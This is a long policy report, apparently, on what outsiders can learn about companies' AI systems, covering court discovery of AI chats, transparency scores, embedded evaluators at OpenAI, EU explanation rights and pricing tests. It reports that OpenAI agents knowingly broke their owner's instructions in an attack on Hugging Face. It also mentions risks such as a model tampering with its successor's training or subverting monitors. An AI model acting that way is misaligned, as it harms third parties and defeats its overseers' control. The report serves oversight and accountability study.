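Lawyers have tried to keep AI conversations out of court by claiming legal privilege, with mixed results. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled on about 31 documents recording a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude about his defense. The defendant argued that the documents were privileged because he had created them to help his lawyers. Rakoff disagreed because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass users' data to third parties, including regulators. The defendant had also used Claude without instruction from his lawyers, and Rakoff added that the answer might have been different if they had told him to use it.

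Levine and Medina describe several contrary rulings. In February, a Michigan federal court refused a demand for a litigant's AI conversations, calling it a fishing expedition. In June, a Texas court protected some ChatGPT conversations as preparation for litigation, but ordered disclosure of any case materials the user had shared with ChatGPT.

These disputes mostly concern people who used AI to prepare for a legal fight. The insurer's agents value claims as part of its everyday business, and American courts don't usually protect ordinary business records in this way. But the insurer could have its lawyers ask the agents the most awkward questions, such as how many of the people it underpaid were really hurt. The answers might then be much harder for a claimant to obtain than the payment records.

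The copyright case against OpenAI shows that courts can also demand millions of AI conversations. In May 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output, including conversations that users had deleted. Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*, 2025). In January 2026 Stein upheld a further order to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. They were a sample from tens of billions, and a protective order governs their use (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). At a minute per conversation, one person working full-time would need about 170 years to read the sample, so the plaintiffs need software to analyze it.

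In March Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million conversations and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The conversations can show whether ChatGPT reproduced newspaper articles, but the plaintiffs still wanted something written by a person as evidence of what OpenAI's leaders were thinking.

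Even these plaintiffs, who include the *New York Times*, say they haven't received everything. In July they asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence, as O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, making them impossible to search. These are one side's allegations, but machine records do have the weakness that a company can lose far more of them at once than it could by shredding memos.

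### Which effect wins

Logs are most useful once somebody already suspects something, because they sit in storage until somebody asks for them. An employee who calls a journalist creates that suspicion. Private law firms, which can demand a company's records once they have a case, were the first to expose only 3% of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied.

Better proof could still make up for fewer informants. Suppose outsiders suspect 100 frauds and can prove half of them. If AI logs raise the share they can prove to 70%, but employees no longer expose anything, outsiders lose 17 suspicions and prove 58 of the remaining 83 frauds, up from 50. But if journalists and industry regulators had also been getting all their information from employees, outsiders would lose 43 suspicions and prove only 40 frauds. The proof rates are invented, but the example shows that the result depends heavily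 on how many other investigators quietly rely on staff.

How much outsiders can understand also depends on how long the logs exist. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company normally deletes businesses' inputs and the models' answers from its logs after 30 days. It never stores this material for customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. The 2025 preservation order didn't cover those customers or ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations indefinitely ended that September. A business can keep its own copies, but it doesn't have to unless a law or a lawsuit requires it.

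The claimant with the sore neck might get the one-line letter in January and not speak to a lawyer until June. If the insurer deletes its agents' logs after 30 days, the record of the reason for the payment will be gone by then, and there will be no adjuster to question. If a law made the insurer keep the logs and a copy of the model for seven years, the lawyer could learn more than forty adjusters would have revealed.

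Somebody also has to be able to demand the logs. The *New York Times* can afford to fight OpenAI for years over millions of conversations, but few lawyers would sue an insurer over a $900 payment. Claimants could share the cost by suing as a group, if enough of them knew they had been underpaid for the same reason. A regulator with the power to inspect the logs wouldn't need a lawsuit, and could look at thousands of small claims together.

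## What do AI developers see of their own systems that outsiders do not?

The companies that build AI models provide the best evidence of how much more an owner can see than an outsider. OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors use their own models to write code, run experiments and test other models, so each is both owner and developer. They have their models' logs and raw reasoning, as well as some models that nobody else can use. In 2025 and 2026 outsiders tried to measure how much of this the companies share, and OpenAI gave a few of them inside access.

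### Scoring companies on what they disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they tell the public about their flagship models. The index has 100 indicators, and a company gets a point for each one on which it discloses enough. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. One indicator covers the energy used in the final training run, and another covers whether users can see the text a model writes while working out its answer.

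The researchers asked 23 companies for reports on their practices. Seven of the 13 companies they scored sent one. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered the information themselves, using AI agents to search and reviewing the results by hand.

Vague answers receive no points in the index hosted by Stanford's research center CRFM. For example, OpenAI had stated that it trained its o3 model on public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers. CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* found this too general to receive the point for explaining how OpenAI acquires data.

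The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. The average had been much higher a year earlier, but the method changed between editions:

| Edition | Companies | Average | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers collected public information |
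| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted reports, often with new information |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | New indicators, and reports from only seven companies |

Scores rose in 2024 largely because the researchers asked companies to fill in reports, in which the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Scores fell in 2025 partly because the scoring was stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers raised the standard for several indicators. They also added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half.

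Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released the one for Gemini 2.5 late. The index is therefore better evidence that disclosure is low than that it fell by 17 points. It is also a year old, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models it covers.

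A low score shows a gap between owner and outsiders only where the company knows the answer itself, which isn't always the case. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, and some may never have measured the overlap. Ten of the 13 also disclosed nothing about energy, water or carbon, but a company that trains a large model gets an electricity bill or a cloud provider's invoice, so it must have at least a decent estimate of the energy used.

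The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. This fits the incentives for disclosure, since business customers can ask hard questions before signing a contract. The largest developers score in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

### Reasoning and models that stay inside

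Developers often keep raw chains of thought to themselves. When the safety lab Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in September 2024, it had no access to the model's chain of thought, so its researchers had to ask o1 to summarize its reasoning. OpenAI warned in the model's system card that it was unclear whether these summaries faithfully represented the underlying reasoning. Even a raw chain of thought may omit what drove an answer, but anyone who has it can at least compare it with the summary.

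Developers have a commercial reason to keep a model's raw reasoning secret. It shows how the model tackles hard problems, and a competitor could use it to train its own model. The insurer has a similar reason to hide its force threshold, but a chain of thought is worth copying even when it contains nothing embarrassing.

Outsiders also can't test a model that a company hasn't released. Some of these models are awaiting release, and others never become products. The main model in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught that incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

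Apollo Research also argues that a model can do serious damage inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. It adds that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, which outsiders can't learn by questioning the model.

### Will the gap widen?

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) responds to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wants a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. Patel would also require that the public have had access to the model for at least 90 days before the company uses it this way.

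Without such a rule, Patel thinks, the leading company will have less and less reason to release its best model. To release one, staff have to build safeguards and a user interface, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model to make slides, none of which helps the company's own research. Each new model could also anger workers whose jobs it threatens and provoke the government. The revenue from selling today's model looks small compared with the reward for reaching superintelligence first. And if AI speeds up research, the same delay in releasing a model will hide a larger difference in ability.

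Some people argue that the best internal models are too dangerous to release. Patel answers that a company that can't trust its safeguards with the public shouldn't trust them while the model builds its own successor. This is a good answer when the danger comes from the model itself, but it is weaker when the danger comes from users. A well-behaved model could still help a determined stranger make a weapon, and a company can choose its staff more carefully than its customers.

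In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck, who works at the safety research group Redwood Research, tries to estimate how far insiders are ahead of outsiders. Buck imagines choosing between a job at a leading AI company and a crystal ball that shows what an outside researcher will know some months from now. Buck guesses that the two would be about equally useful for making AI go well if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead. AI company staff whom Buck asked gave a similar median answer.

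Developers' lead over outsiders is smaller than the index scores might suggest. Buck thinks companies have few technical secrets that matter for safety, and notes that models with downloadable weights are not far behind the closed ones. Staff also know little about rival companies and don't see everything in their own. The lead was larger in the past. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for around ten months, but competition has since pushed companies to release models sooner.

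Buck is an unusually well-informed outsider who has friends at the leading companies and hears gossip. A journalist starting from public documents would be much further behind, and a claimant further still. The figure also averages over many kinds of information, so an outsider could be only weeks behind on what models can do but never find out about a particular failure.

Patel and Buck differ mainly about the near future. Buck expects the insiders' lead to shrink at first, as long as several companies compete closely, then perhaps to grow a great deal if AI research puts one company well ahead. A leader that doesn't fear its rivals can wait. The two agree about that later stage, and Buck adds that companies may be most secretive when information matters most. If progress were twice as fast, an outsider who was still 2.5 months behind would miss as much progress as one who is five months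 behind today.

Patel's rule would close only part of this gap. Users of a released model can find out what it does, but they can't see how the company trained it or what went wrong in the process. Buck considers this knowledge of training the insiders' most important advantage, ahead of learning early what a model can do. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download their flagship models, yet they averaged only 30 out of 100 for transparency in the index.

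### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three outsiders examine some of what its own staff could see. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The third was Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

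The inquiry is evidence about how an owner's knowledge reaches outsiders. Because the agents in this incident knowingly broke the instructions of their owner, OpenAI, it is not evidence about how well a faithful AI would explain itself.

The investigators agreed on terms with OpenAI on July 29 and began work on its premises that evening. They had planned to stay two days but spent six there in all, because OpenAI invited them back twice in August, partly to fix gaps in the data that the investigators had pointed out in their drafts. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

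OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them roughly $400,000 in credits to analyze the material with its models and raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens, or word fragments, a minute. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI. Without the credits, an outsider with the same files could have done little with them in six days.

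OpenAI chose the period the inquiry covered, June 26 to July 13, and the parties agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The agreement excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators could not ask how the behavior had arisen in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern, which are probably the questions a regulator would most want answered.

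The result was three quite different views of one event:

| | OpenAI | The investigators | Readers of the public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | Whatever its systems had recorded | About 1,300 transcripts | Up to thirty excerpts, plus paraphrases |
| The main model | Held it, but had shut it down | Could not query it | Could not query it |
| How OpenAI trained and used that model | Its own records | Some context | Less, after a redaction |
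| Other data | Direct access | On request | What the report describes |
| Period | Any | June 26 to July 13 | June 26 to July 13 |

The biggest loss came at publication. The private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the investigators replaced some of the others with labeled paraphrases, which readers can understand but can't check. OpenAI could also redact any other non-public information. The report states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

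The investigators had some ways to check what OpenAI gave them. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. From this they concluded that the agents in their files accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing. They were less able to check OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted. They saw no sign of redaction, but an outsider can't easily prove that nothing has been removed.

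METR praised OpenAI for bringing in outsiders while its own investigation was still under way, answering questions openly and sharing more data when they asked. It called the exercise an excellent precedent. The praise seems deserved, because OpenAI gave the investigators far more than they could have gathered themselves and could easily have stopped after the first two days.

But a footnote describes pressures on the report beyond the redaction rules. METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. The investigators knew that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outside investigators after the next serious incident, and they write that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

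Their honest disclosure gives readers a reason to trust the facts more than the tone, but readers still can't tell which sentences were softened. An inspector with a legal right to enter would not need to worry about being invited back.

OpenAI also had less to lose by cooperating because Hugging Face had its own evidence of the attack and published a timeline, so silence would not have kept the incident secret. A failure that harmed nobody outside the company would be a harder test of OpenAI's openness. OpenAI provided some evidence on this in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, where it described related behavior in training that went back to May. However, it gave the talk after the attack, when people were already asking questions.

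### What may an embedded assessor publish?

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised a more lasting arrangement. Anthropic pledged to host independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and on September 12 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

Researchers soon proposed what such a promise should involve. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising serious concerns. The assessments should cover at least how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the pledges but warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access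 or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone reading their reasoning would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities within that run, and has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.
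- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce's embedded assessors at OpenAI will see much more than a user does. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists raw chains of thought, transcripts from past training runs, internal safety documents and at least one unreleased model. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its embedded staff after screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

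OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information in what it publishes, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The ban on publishing those results is stricter than the terms of the summer inquiry, which published a long account of an internal-only model. If a similar model misbehaved during the pilot, Transluce could report it to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gets the unredacted findings, but not to the public.

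According to the terms of its agreement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research may publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or the evaluators can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor failed for a week in October. If the logs show the failure, Apollo Research has independent evidence. If it has only the engineer's word and OpenAI declines to attest, readers may learn that OpenAI declined and how this limited the conclusions, but they may never learn about the monitor's failure.

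This rule is fair in one respect, because an engineer may be wrong or may know only part of the story. But it also gives the company a say over one of the best sources outsiders have. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, employees exposed more corporate frauds than any other group, and they did so without first asking their employer to confirm the story.

The agreements also contain real protections. OpenAI can't ask Apollo Research to redact a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse without good cause.

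NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is voluntarily holding the assessments with credible partners, but concludes that they don't fulfill the September pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI presents the program as meeting commitments it made under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible.

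OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Transluce intends to return in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details. Starting small is reasonable when nobody has much experience letting outsiders work with a company's most valuable secrets. The restriction on internal-only models is harder to defend as a general practice. If Patel is right, the public will know less and less about those models. A short delay before publication would protect most commercial secrets.

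## What can affected people and journalists find out?

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. The credit agency that assessed her, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, sent her information showing that her credit standing was very good. She could see that this didn't match the assessment, but not why. Her attempt to find out reached the EU's highest court, the CJEU, which ruled on it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

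### An explanation, but not a formula

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to provide that information. The agency went to court, arguing that it didn't have to tell her more because of a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The court found that the agency had told her little beyond the fact that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which didn't explain her score.

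The agency then disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. The customer challenged the City's decision in court, which asked an expert what the agency should hand over. The expert listed her personal data, the formula, the value the agency had given her on each factor, and the ranges of data that were given the same value. The expert said the agency should also let her check all this by supplying a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

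The EU court, by contrast, held that a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, even if the system is complex. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people couldn't use either to contest the decision. The court suggested that the agency might instead tell the customer how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. The agency would also have to explain any difference between the assessment it had described to her and the one the phone company relied on.

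A company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret can't simply refuse to provide it. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access in such cases, but the EU court ruled that a country can't decide them in advance.

If the car insurer operated in Vienna and its agents valued claims without human involvement, the claimant with the sore neck could use this ruling to ask how they valued the claim. A good answer would be that the agents estimated a weak impact from the photograph of the bumper, and that a stronger impact would have led to a higher payment. That is close to what the director learned. If the insurer claimed that the exact threshold was a secret, a judge could examine it.

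The claimant would still have trouble checking the answer. Other people's scores or payments would go to the authority or court, not straight to the person who asked. The bank that told a rejected applicant about income and years in the job, but not sex, would have to list sex among the data it used. If it didn't, the applicant probably couldn't tell. The process can also be very slow. In a dispute about €10 a month, more than five years passed between the agency's defeat in 2019 and the EU court's answer.

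### Newer rights in Europe

The GDPR's right applies to decisions that a company makes solely by automated means, so an insurer might avoid it by having an employee approve each payment. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a company takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person makes the final choice. People can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of such a decision if it significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

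It is unclear whether the right in Article 86 already applies. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act with its July 2026 amendments (Osborne Clarke, 2026), Article 86 took effect with most of the Act on August 2, 2026, but the rules that classify these systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2, 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* stresses that the delay covers only the chapter containing those rules, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. One could therefore argue that the right already exists, but it is hard to see how it would work before the classification rules apply. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will mostly stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly.

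People have tried to use the right early. Inside Global Tech (2025) describes a Bulgarian case in which a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer invoked Article 86 to challenge the automatic calculation of the fees. The Bulgarian court sent 17 questions to the EU court. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Adam Leon Smith (2026) thinks neither this case nor a second one can succeed under Article 86 yet.

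Article 86 may not cover the claimant even after 2027, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not the valuation of car insurance claims.

### Reasons for refusing credit in America

American lenders had to explain refusals of credit long before anyone used language models, and they still do. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has quoted the further requirement that those reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

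The duty is still in force, but the CFPB has withdrawn much of its advice on how to meet it. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents while it reviewed them, including one on refusals based on complex algorithms (PYMNTS, *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*). The withdrawal was not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

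From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection.

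### One letter at a time

Each of these rights entitles one person to an explanation of one decision. A lender could truthfully tell a thousand rejected applicants that their incomes were too low. None of them would learn that it had rejected twice as many people from one neighborhood as from another, though the lender can find this out with a single query.

Regulation B used to address such patterns through its "effects test", which could make a lender liable for a neutral-looking policy that disproportionately hurt a protected group. A CFPB rule removed the test effective July 21, 2026, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) and three other organizations have challenged the rule in court. An uneven pattern doesn't prove that a lender is unfair, since incomes also differ between neighborhoods. But people who get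 only their own letters can't see the pattern, so they can't begin to argue about whether it is unfair.

They could try to pool their letters to find the insurer's force threshold. This might work well, because a few dozen explanations of the kind the EU court suggested would narrow it down. Pooling would work badly for finding out how often the threshold is wrong. Suppose the insurer pays 10,000 people less because of the threshold, and 2,000 of them are really injured. If 10% of the injured people ask for an explanation and share it, but only 1% of the others do, the pool will contain 200 injured people and 80 uninjured ones. Judging from the pool, the insurer would seem to be wrong 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. The insurer could fairly dismiss the 71% as unrepresentative without disclosing the true figure.

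### What came out about nH Predict

A lawsuit can reveal the pattern, as one against the American insurer UnitedHealth shows, but it takes years. UnitedHealth runs Medicare Advantage plans, private health plans that the government pays to cover older and disabled people. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital.

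The families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that the company used nH Predict to replace doctors' judgment and end coverage too early, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. No court has yet decided which side is right.

That same month the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth had set a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. Its reporters had internal documents and accounts from former employees, who said staff risked discipline if they missed the target. UnitedHealth maintained that the tool was only a guide.

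Different people got very different information, at very different times:

| | When | What they could see |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | From July 2019, when UnitedHealth says it began using the tool | Its predictions, the company's denials and staff evaluations |
| Patients | When coverage was about to end | A notice with the end date and instructions for appealing |
| Reporters | 2023 | Some internal documents and former employees' accounts |
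| Plaintiffs' lawyers | Spring 2026 | Tens of thousands of documents, but not the tool's data, rules or code |
| The court | From November 2023 | What the two sides file |

The managers' row describes what information they had access to, not what any of them had concluded. One manager may have known about the targets and another about the denials, as at the imaginary insurer.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims in the case because federal law overrides them, but he allowed claims for breach of contract and bad faith to proceed. UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the main question is whether they did. That August the company asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the patients named in the suit, but the court refused.

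The most important ruling on disclosure came in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026). On March 9, 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how the nH Predict tool works, what the company hoped to gain from it, and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce projected savings on claims for care after a hospital stay, records of its internal AI Review Board, and evaluations of the staff who recommended care. Some of this material goes back to 2017, so that the plaintiffs can compare the company's practices before and after it adopted the tool.

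The order cites an October 2024 Senate staff report as confirming that UnitedHealth's denial rate for these claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing doesn't show that the tool caused the increase or that the denials were wrong, both of which the plaintiffs still have to argue.

Elkins refused to order the release of the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind nH Predict because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. This makes sense in a case about who made the decisions. But the plaintiffs could win and still not know whether the tool's predictions were accurate. A patient whose doctor did make the decision, but relied on a bad prediction, would learn little from their victory.

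The order also shows how much the plaintiffs depend on human employees. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of its staff had been involved in ending coverage. Elkins ordered it to name those who had worked on 300 patients' cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers can now look for witnesses among the people named. If AI agents had done the work, UnitedHealth might have had almost nobody to name.

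Hilton (2026) reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* that UnitedHealth got an extension until April 29 to produce the records because they were complex and covered nearly a decade. By then, almost seven years had passed since UnitedHealth began using the tool. On September 1, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the suit and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts. The documents go to the plaintiffs' lawyers, while reporters and other patients generally see only what someone files publicly or presents at a trial.

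### Buying the same groceries 437 times

Outsiders can sometimes find a pattern without the company's help. In September 2025, Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups tested whether the grocery delivery app Instacart charged people different prices for the same goods. Their report, *Same Cart Different Price* (Groundwork Collaborative, 2025), describes live tests with 437 shoppers across four cities, in which volunteers added the same items to their carts at the same time. A later presentation by Gardner and Gedye (2026) describes five controlled experiments in which volunteers used the same store at the same time and took screenshots of the prices.

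This design rules out the most obvious innocent explanations for a price difference. Prices often vary between stores and during the day, but that can't explain why two people see different prices for the same box of crackers in the same store at the same moment.

A study of Instacart found that nearly three-quarters of the items appeared at two to five different prices, and that the total for the same basket varied by 7% on average, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Study found Instacart showed different prices to different shoppers*. At one Seattle store, some shoppers saw crackers at $3.99 and others at $4.89, according to 6abc's *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments*. KRGV reports that one basket at a Safeway in the Seattle area cost some shoppers about $114 and others nearly $124.

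The researchers also estimated that such pricing could cost a typical family as much as $1,200 a year. That estimate is less certain than the prices themselves. If it is based on the 7% difference, a family would lose that much only if it spent about $17,000 a year on groceries and consistently got the higher prices. A family that got high prices on some items and low prices on others would lose much less.

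Instacart replied that the tests helped retailers keep prices affordable, according to KSL's *Instacart's AI technology is hiking prices as much as 20%*. Fortune (2025) reports that the testing program was meant to show retailers what prices customers would pay. Instacart ended the program on December 22, about two weeks after the report came out. Retailers can no longer use Eversight, the AI pricing technology behind the tests, to run them on Instacart. BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation* quotes the company's promise that families shopping for the same items, at the same time and from the same store location, would now see the same prices. Anyone with enough volunteers can check this promise by repeating the test.

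### Measurements and leaked documents

The screenshots from the Instacart test showed what the app did, but not whether the company assigned prices at random or used what it knew about each shopper. Researchers could test for personal pricing by recruiting, say, 200 new customers and 200 regular ones and comparing their prices, but they would first have to guess which characteristic the company might be using. They would also struggle to learn who at the company or the retailer had approved the experiments, or how much the results had been worth.

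Internal documents can answer those questions. STAT's documents showed what naviHealth wanted its staff to do, which no number of denial letters could have proved. But a target for staff doesn't show how many patients lost care they needed, and reporters who see only a few documents may miss others that reflect better on the company. Reporters also need someone inside who has the documents and is willing to share them. The best evidence comes from using both methods. If reporters had a document ordering higher prices for regular customers, a test with volunteers could show whether the app charged those customers more.

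Tests like the one on Instacart only work where outsiders can repeat the same transaction. Shoppers can put the same peanut butter in their carts and compare prices, but outsiders can't send a car insurer many identical injury claims without inventing them, which would be fraud. Journalists could collect car insurance quotes this way, since getting a quote doesn't require an accident, but they couldn't test how much insurers pay for injuries.

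### Asking platforms for their data

European researchers have a legal route to some of the patterns that only companies can see. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets "vetted" researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Vetted researchers must belong to a research organization and be independent of commercial interests, so most journalists can't apply on their own. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains that researchers can also ask a platform directly for data that is already public. The regulator handles many requests because several large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

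The process for requesting internal data opened on October 28, 2025. A national regulator has 80 working days to check a request and send it to the platform. The platform can then ask for changes, which may take as many as 30 more days, and can also request mediation, according to Tech Policy Press.

One team applied for data from TikTok on the first day it could. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot project on how the process should work. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), the team reports that the Irish regulator rejected the request on February 19, 2026, because it fell short on five of seven criteria. Among other things, the researchers hadn't proved that they qualified as vetted researchers or shown well enough that they could keep the data secure. These problems seem fixable with a better application, and a regulator should be careful with data about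 millions of people. But if people who had helped test the process failed on most of the criteria, newcomers will probably find it hard too.

By May 20, 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests for Big Tech data, but none had received any, according to a European Commission official quoted in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). The official said the process was improving as researchers got more guidance. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that the Commission and national regulators met the platforms on May 19 to prepare for the first requests.

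If Article 40 starts to work, outsiders could learn much more from it than from individual explanations. Researchers could study how a platform's recommendations affect millions of teenagers, rather than just why one teenager was shown one video. But the law doesn't cover banks, health insurers or car insurers, so nobody can use it to find out how many people with real neck injuries were paid too little.

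## Does telling the regulator inform the public?

An insurance examiner with the power to inspect the insurer's records could ask how many people with real neck injuries it had underpaid. For the public to learn anything, the examiner has to receive a true answer, understand it and be free to repeat it. Regulators have failed at each step, and a law can fix one without fixing the others.

### How Volkswagen passed its tests

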